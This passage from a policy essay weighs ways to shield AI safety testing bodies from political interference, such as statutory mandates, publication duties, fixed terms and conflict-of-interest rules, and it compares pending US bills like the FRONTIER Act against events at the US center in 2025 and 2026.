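| Audits | Exposed skipped steps but reversed no appointment | Had found incomplete disclosures in 2009, which Kennedy later cited |
| Outside experts | Recommended a stricter limit, which came years later | Gave doctors and states other advice within months |

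The committee's role in federal benefits laws was the safeguard that worked fastest. Because those laws attached consequences to the committee's advice, the medical groups could show that bypassing it cost them money, and the judge had something concrete to enforce. FACA's balance rule worked more slowly and may not hold on appeal. It also depended on a charter that listed the expertise members needed, and officials could rewrite that charter.

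Few such legal requirements apply to AI advisory bodies in the United States. No insurer or company has to act on a PCAST report, and the council has no comparably specific list of required expertise. Someone who sued over its lack of AI safety researchers would therefore have a much harder case than the pediatricians had.

Even when plaintiffs won, the delay mattered. By the time judges struck down the EPA's grant rule, the official review of particle pollution was nearly finished. The vaccine committee's votes had shaped federal advice for months before Murphy suspended them. An AI model can become the most capable on the market and be surpassed in less time than either lawsuit took.

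## How could an AI safety body be protected without escaping democratic control?

An elected government can choose what an AI safety body studies without controlling what it finds. In the United States, a law that fixed the center's tasks and required it to publish its results would have addressed the narrower mandate and the order to stop publishing, two of the main interventions of 2025 and 2026. Protecting its director from dismissal would be much harder. Debate over the leading AI bills in Congress has focused on what the government may do to AI companies.

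### The case for political control

If an AI model helps someone shut down a power grid, voters will hold the government responsible, but they cannot vote out a laboratory director. In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. Such standards could keep products off the market, so someone voters can replace should be accountable for them. The letter also asked for independent evaluations of advanced models, and its signatories evidently saw no conflict between the two requests.

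Elected officials also have to set priorities, because no institute can study everything. Transformer reported that the US center had about $15 million in 2026, counting half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The center's choice between hiring someone to work on biological weapons and someone to work on biased decisions about benefits depends on which harms matter most, and scientists have no better claim to settle that than anyone else.

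Some tests involve government secrets. In its proposal for a larger center, FAS gives the example of testing a model with sensitive data on nuclear weapons design. An official responsible for those secrets has to decide who may see them.

Politicians may also need to correct a body that has come under the influence of industry or one school of thought. Many testers come from the same few companies and agree about which risks are most serious. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees opposed the expected hiring of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. They feared his links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put much of its money into preventing extreme risks, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Officials hired him anyway, and Transformer still described him as the center's head of AI safety in 2026. Even if the employees were wrong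 about Christiano, a body might drift toward one group's concerns, and nobody could correct it if elected officials had no power to do so.

But control by politicians is not always democratic, because voters cannot hold anyone responsible for a decision if they cannot tell who made it. The Commerce Department formally made the 2026 decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but according to Transformer, it came out of a struggle for influence among Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Bessent, several business leaders and others. The democratic argument therefore supports public instructions from named officials much better than private instructions.

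### Goals and findings

Economists have faced a similar problem with central banks. In a 1994 paper, Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished a bank's freedom to choose its goal from its freedom to choose how to reach it. In Britain, the chancellor sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. The Treasury can override the bank in an emergency, but only through an order that goes before Parliament.

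An AI institute could work much the same way. Ministers might tell it to concentrate on hacking and biological weapons, and the staff would then design the tests, run them and report what they found. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* cites similar advice from a panel of experts on government laboratories. The panel felt that the most effective sponsors set only "the what" and let the laboratory determine "the how".

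This line is hard to draw, because whoever picks the questions can avoid unwelcome answers. A minister could avoid an unwelcome report on American models, for example, by never asking for them to be tested. One reasonable rule is that officials may direct an institute in general terms, in writing and in public, before anyone knows the results. Kyle's 2025 letter ruling out work on bias would meet this rule, because he sent it to Parliament and his critics could argue with him. The White House's reported instruction of June 2026 would not, because it was private and covered reports on completed tests as well as future ones.

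The rule does not help with dangers that no minister has thought of. To study those, an institute needs some money that its scientists can spend on questions they choose themselves, as academics do in one part of Canada's program.

### Writing the center into law

The US center still has no basis in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in June 2026, would write its existing work into law and authorize $20 million a year. Transformer reported that lawmakers had wanted more money but that a House procedural rule limited them to that amount.

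The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan, went further. It would have moved the center out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, and authorized $100 million a year, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office. Her office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* says the commerce secretary would have appointed the center's director. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Transformer blamed the draft's limits on state AI laws for its poor prospects.

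A law of this kind protects the tasks it lists. If Congress wrote the center's 2026 tasks into law, a later secretary could not easily drop the testing of biological risks. But Congress would also be preserving the cuts of June 2025, and a government that wanted the center to study discrimination again might need a new law. Congress would also still have to provide any money the law authorized through a separate bill each year.

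### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Three more ambitious bills were before Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the clearest rules on appointment. Obernolte introduced it in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no Senate vote, fixed term or limit on dismissal. American courts normally assume that an official who can appoint someone can also dismiss them, unless the law says otherwise. On that basis, the under secretary would be no safer in the job than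 Burns was.

The July bill puts most of its publication duties on companies. Large developers would have to publish a redacted yearly audit, and every frontier developer would have to report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time it was deployed. The very largest developers would also have to hire private verifiers, licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether the companies were controlling the risks. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the verifiers' reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests once the under secretary had them. A journalist could therefore read a company's redacted audit but could not use the law to get the verifiers' assessment.

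The bill does more to make political decisions visible. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, though a preliminary finding would allow a 45-day suspension. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order, and no other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds.

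Under such a rule, the officials who fought over Mythos and Fable would have had to persuade one secretary to sign an explanation. They might still have avoided the rule by using export controls, as the administration did, because the bill's exclusive procedure covers only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk.

Trahan released a revised bill in November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it added a category of risk for AI systems that improve themselves. It also no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined the new bill by December 4.

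Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model and would rely on private verifiers to test it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would let the US center require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) stresses the draft's civil penalties, emergency powers and outside checks on companies.

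Neither that announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison discusses who would appoint or dismiss the regulator's head, or whether government evaluators would have to publish their findings. These details would matter more under MONITOR and SAFE AI, because a company refused approval could lose billions of dollars. It would have much more reason to ask the White House to intervene than a company facing some embarrassment over a test report does today.

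Giving the center more power would also make its director harder to protect from dismissal. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a law limiting when the director could be fired might survive in court if the center only tested and reported, but probably not if it set limits on companies' research. Congress could reduce this problem by having a separate body test models and publish the results, while the secretary, whom the president can fire, decides whether to block them. The public could then see if the secretary approved a model that had done badly.

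### A laboratory run under contract

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a second institution for the Commerce Department, the National AI Laboratory. It would be a federally funded research and development center, which the government pays for but an outside organization runs. One example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages for NASA.

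One of the main arguments for this arrangement is that a contractor can pay more than the civil service. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the maximum for most government employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times that maximum. A small version of the laboratory might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a larger one, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defense research center with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million.

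Scientists at such a laboratory work for the contractor, so no White House official can fire them directly. Federal procurement rules have long required these centers to be objective and independent. But the sponsoring agency decides whether to renew the agreement, usually for no more than five years at a time. The federation acknowledges that the Energy Department's closer oversight of its laboratories led to complaints of micromanagement.

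The contractor may have other reasons to give in. Universities depend on the federal government for research grants and student aid, and in June 2025 the president of the University of Virginia resigned, reportedly under pressure from the Justice Department. A company or nonprofit with fewer federal contracts might be harder to pressure, but it would have less experience running a secure laboratory.

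The proposed laboratory would also have a conflict of interest, because its tasks would include both testing American models for security flaws and helping to promote American AI exports. The federation wants the US center to oversee the laboratory, so anyone who controlled the center would have some influence over it. Recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to set up.

### Fixed terms and the consent of legislators

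Britain could give its AI institute the same kind of protection as its budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility. Parliament would make the institute a separate body, give its head a fixed term, and require a committee of MPs to approve any dismissal. Ministers would still choose the candidate and set the institute's goals.

The Senate could vote on a director's appointment, but it could not veto a dismissal. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not keep the power to remove an official who carries out the laws, except by impeachment.

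Congress could instead require advance notice and reasons for a firing, as it already does for inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without the required 30 days' notice. The rule didn't prevent the firings, but it made the violation clear. A judge ruled that September that Trump had broken the law, but declined to reinstate the inspectors general.

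Congress could also employ some testers itself. The president cannot fire the head of its Government Accountability Office, who serves a 15-year term, and *Slaughter* left Congress free to create agencies like this one. But AI companies have signed their testing agreements with the Commerce Department, and most classified information belongs to agencies that answer to the president. Congress has not always protected its own experts either. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment by ending the office's funding.

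The federation's other proposal is an enlarged center called CAISI+, which would cost an estimated $67 million to $155 million a year to run. By law, its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing. The plan does not limit the director's dismissal or require the center to publish test results. The director would have much more influence under this plan but would probably be less secure, since any president would want a principal adviser they trusted.

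CAISI+ includes a good answer to the worry about captured experts. Congress would authorize it for five years, the Government Accountability Office would review it after three, and the National Academies would study the rigor of its science. If the staff had become too close to industry or had neglected important risks, politicians could act on a published review by people who understood the work, rather than on a rumor about someone's former employer.

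### A duty to publish, with a classified annex

Congress often requires agencies to write unclassified reports and lets them add a classified annex. A law could require the US center to publish such a report within, say, 60 days of a model's release. The public part would give the scores, the general method and whether the developer had fixed the flaws. Instructions that could help an attacker would go in the annex, which the relevant congressional committees could read.

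Officials could get around this by classifying too much. A presidential order on classification forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but the officials who might be embarrassed often apply the rule themselves. Officials could also avoid a report by canceling the test. A public list of every test the center starts, with the model's name and the date, would make both tactics easier to see.

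A legal duty to publish would also help staff who received an improper order. Federal law protects employees who report a violation of law, with exceptions for classified information. A tester who complained about the June 2026 instruction would have had to argue that it was an abuse of authority or something similarly serious. If the law had required publication, the tester could have pointed to the missed deadline.

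The main drawback is that companies might stop cooperating. They voluntarily let the center test their unreleased models, and some would hesitate if they knew that a bad result had to be made public. The duty would therefore work best if access were compulsory, as it would be under the SAFE AI Act. Until then, Congress could limit the duty to models already released, which staff can test without the company's permission, though usually with the safeguards on.

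### Testers who come from AI companies

A cooling-off rule makes people wait before they move between an AI company and a body that tests its models. The European Food Safety Authority's two-year exclusion could be copied, but someone who left an AI company in late 2024 would have missed several generations of models by late 2026. Few researchers would stay out of the industry that long for the chance of a job on a government salary.

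Federal ethics rules already limit testers' work on a recent employer. A better rule would also require testers to publish their interests. A separate waiting period could apply when they leave, since a tester who hopes to join a company next year has a reason to go easy on it now. A clear rule would have spared Elizabeth Kelly questions about her move from the center to Anthropic, which did not show that she had gone easy on the company.

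The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require private verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry before they could get a license, and to report where their money comes from. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how independent they are.

Those rules protect verifiers from companies but do little to protect them from the government. The under secretary would issue their licenses and could revoke them. The bill limits this power by listing the grounds for revocation, but some of these grounds leave room for judgment, such as a finding that new technology has made a verifier's methods obsolete. The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on licenses, which would help protect verifiers if the under secretary had to publish the panels' advice.

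### More than one tester

A government that silences one tester may not be able to silence the others, but a second tester is useful only if the same official cannot stop both. The UK institute kept reporting on American models when the US center did not. In September 2026, however, it lost access to new American models for 17 days, reportedly at the White House's request.

American states could provide another check because their officials do not answer to the president. In its account of the Great American AI Act, Trahan's office defended sharing enforcement with state attorneys general because it means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The July FRONTIER bill would also have sent companies' audits to any state attorney general who asked for them. California went further in November, proposing emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories.

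However, several bodies would compete for the same few specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a plan for mandatory testing by a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that with only about five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones. It also warns that a testing requirement can be only as strong as the center's ability to keep up with new models.

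One well-funded public institute, with a few outside groups repeating its most important tests, would probably need fewer people than a large market of verifiers. At least some of the repeated tests should use different methods, because two bodies that use the same public benchmarks can make the same mistake.

### Three events, six designs

The table shows how each design would have affected three events at the US center: the removal of Burns after four days, the June 2026 instruction to stop publishing, and the change of name and mandate in June 2025. "Exposed" means the event could still have happened, but outsiders would have learned of it or had firmer grounds for objecting.

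| Design | Director removed within days | Order to stop publishing | New name and narrower mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and budget fixed by law | Untouched | Untouched, unless publishing is one of the tasks | Prevented for the tasks listed |
| Laboratory run under contract | Prevented on paper, but only for the laboratory's own director | Depends on the contract | Exposed, if changes to the contract are public |
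| Fixed term with legislators' consent | Prevented in Britain; at most exposed in the US | Untouched | Untouched |
| Duty to publish, with a classified annex | Untouched | Prevented, or exposed if officials classify too much | Untouched |
| Declared interests and cooling-off periods | Exposed | Untouched | Untouched |
| Several bodies checking one another | Untouched | Not prevented, but other results remain available | Partly offset if another body continues the work |

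Burns's removal is the hardest of the three to prevent. A fixed term with limits on dismissal would have let him challenge it in court, but judges take months and do not always reinstate people. A conflict-of-interest rule barring recent employees of AI companies would have stopped the Commerce Department from choosing him. If the rule had instead let him serve but kept him out of work on Anthropic, the White House could not easily have presented his past employment as a conflict. It might still have dismissed him, but its political motive would have been easier to see.

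Since nobody can reliably stop a president from removing a director, Congress could try to make removal matter less. It could have a senior career scientist automatically become acting head when the job is empty, and give career staff the final say over the text of test reports. The White House would then gain less from firing a director or leaving the job unfilled. But a permanent director would also have less authority, which might put off good candidates.

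A new law would probably make the most difference in preventing another instruction to stop publishing. That instruction concerned findings, not goals, so the democratic case for it is weak once a classified annex has dealt with the security concerns. None of the other American designs would have stopped it. Even a director with a secure term might have agreed to pause publication.

The case for preventing the 2025 change of mandate is much weaker. Trump had won an election, and a new government may reasonably prefer work on biological weapons to work on discrimination. A law listing the center's tasks would have blocked Lutnick's choice, but it would also block a later president from reversing it. It might be fairer to let the secretary change the mandate by publishing an order that gives reasons and allows Congress time to object.

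A law could do little to stop a president from having the body use a different name. In September 2025, Trump told the Defense Department to use "Department of War" as a secondary title, without waiting for Congress to change its legal name.

A law with three of these parts would cost little compared with a new laboratory. It would list tasks that a secretary can change only in public, impose a duty to publish, and set rules on conflicts of interest. Trump would have to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto, and he has little reason to welcome limits on his own officials. But Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and they could attach a duty to publish to a spending bill that he needs.
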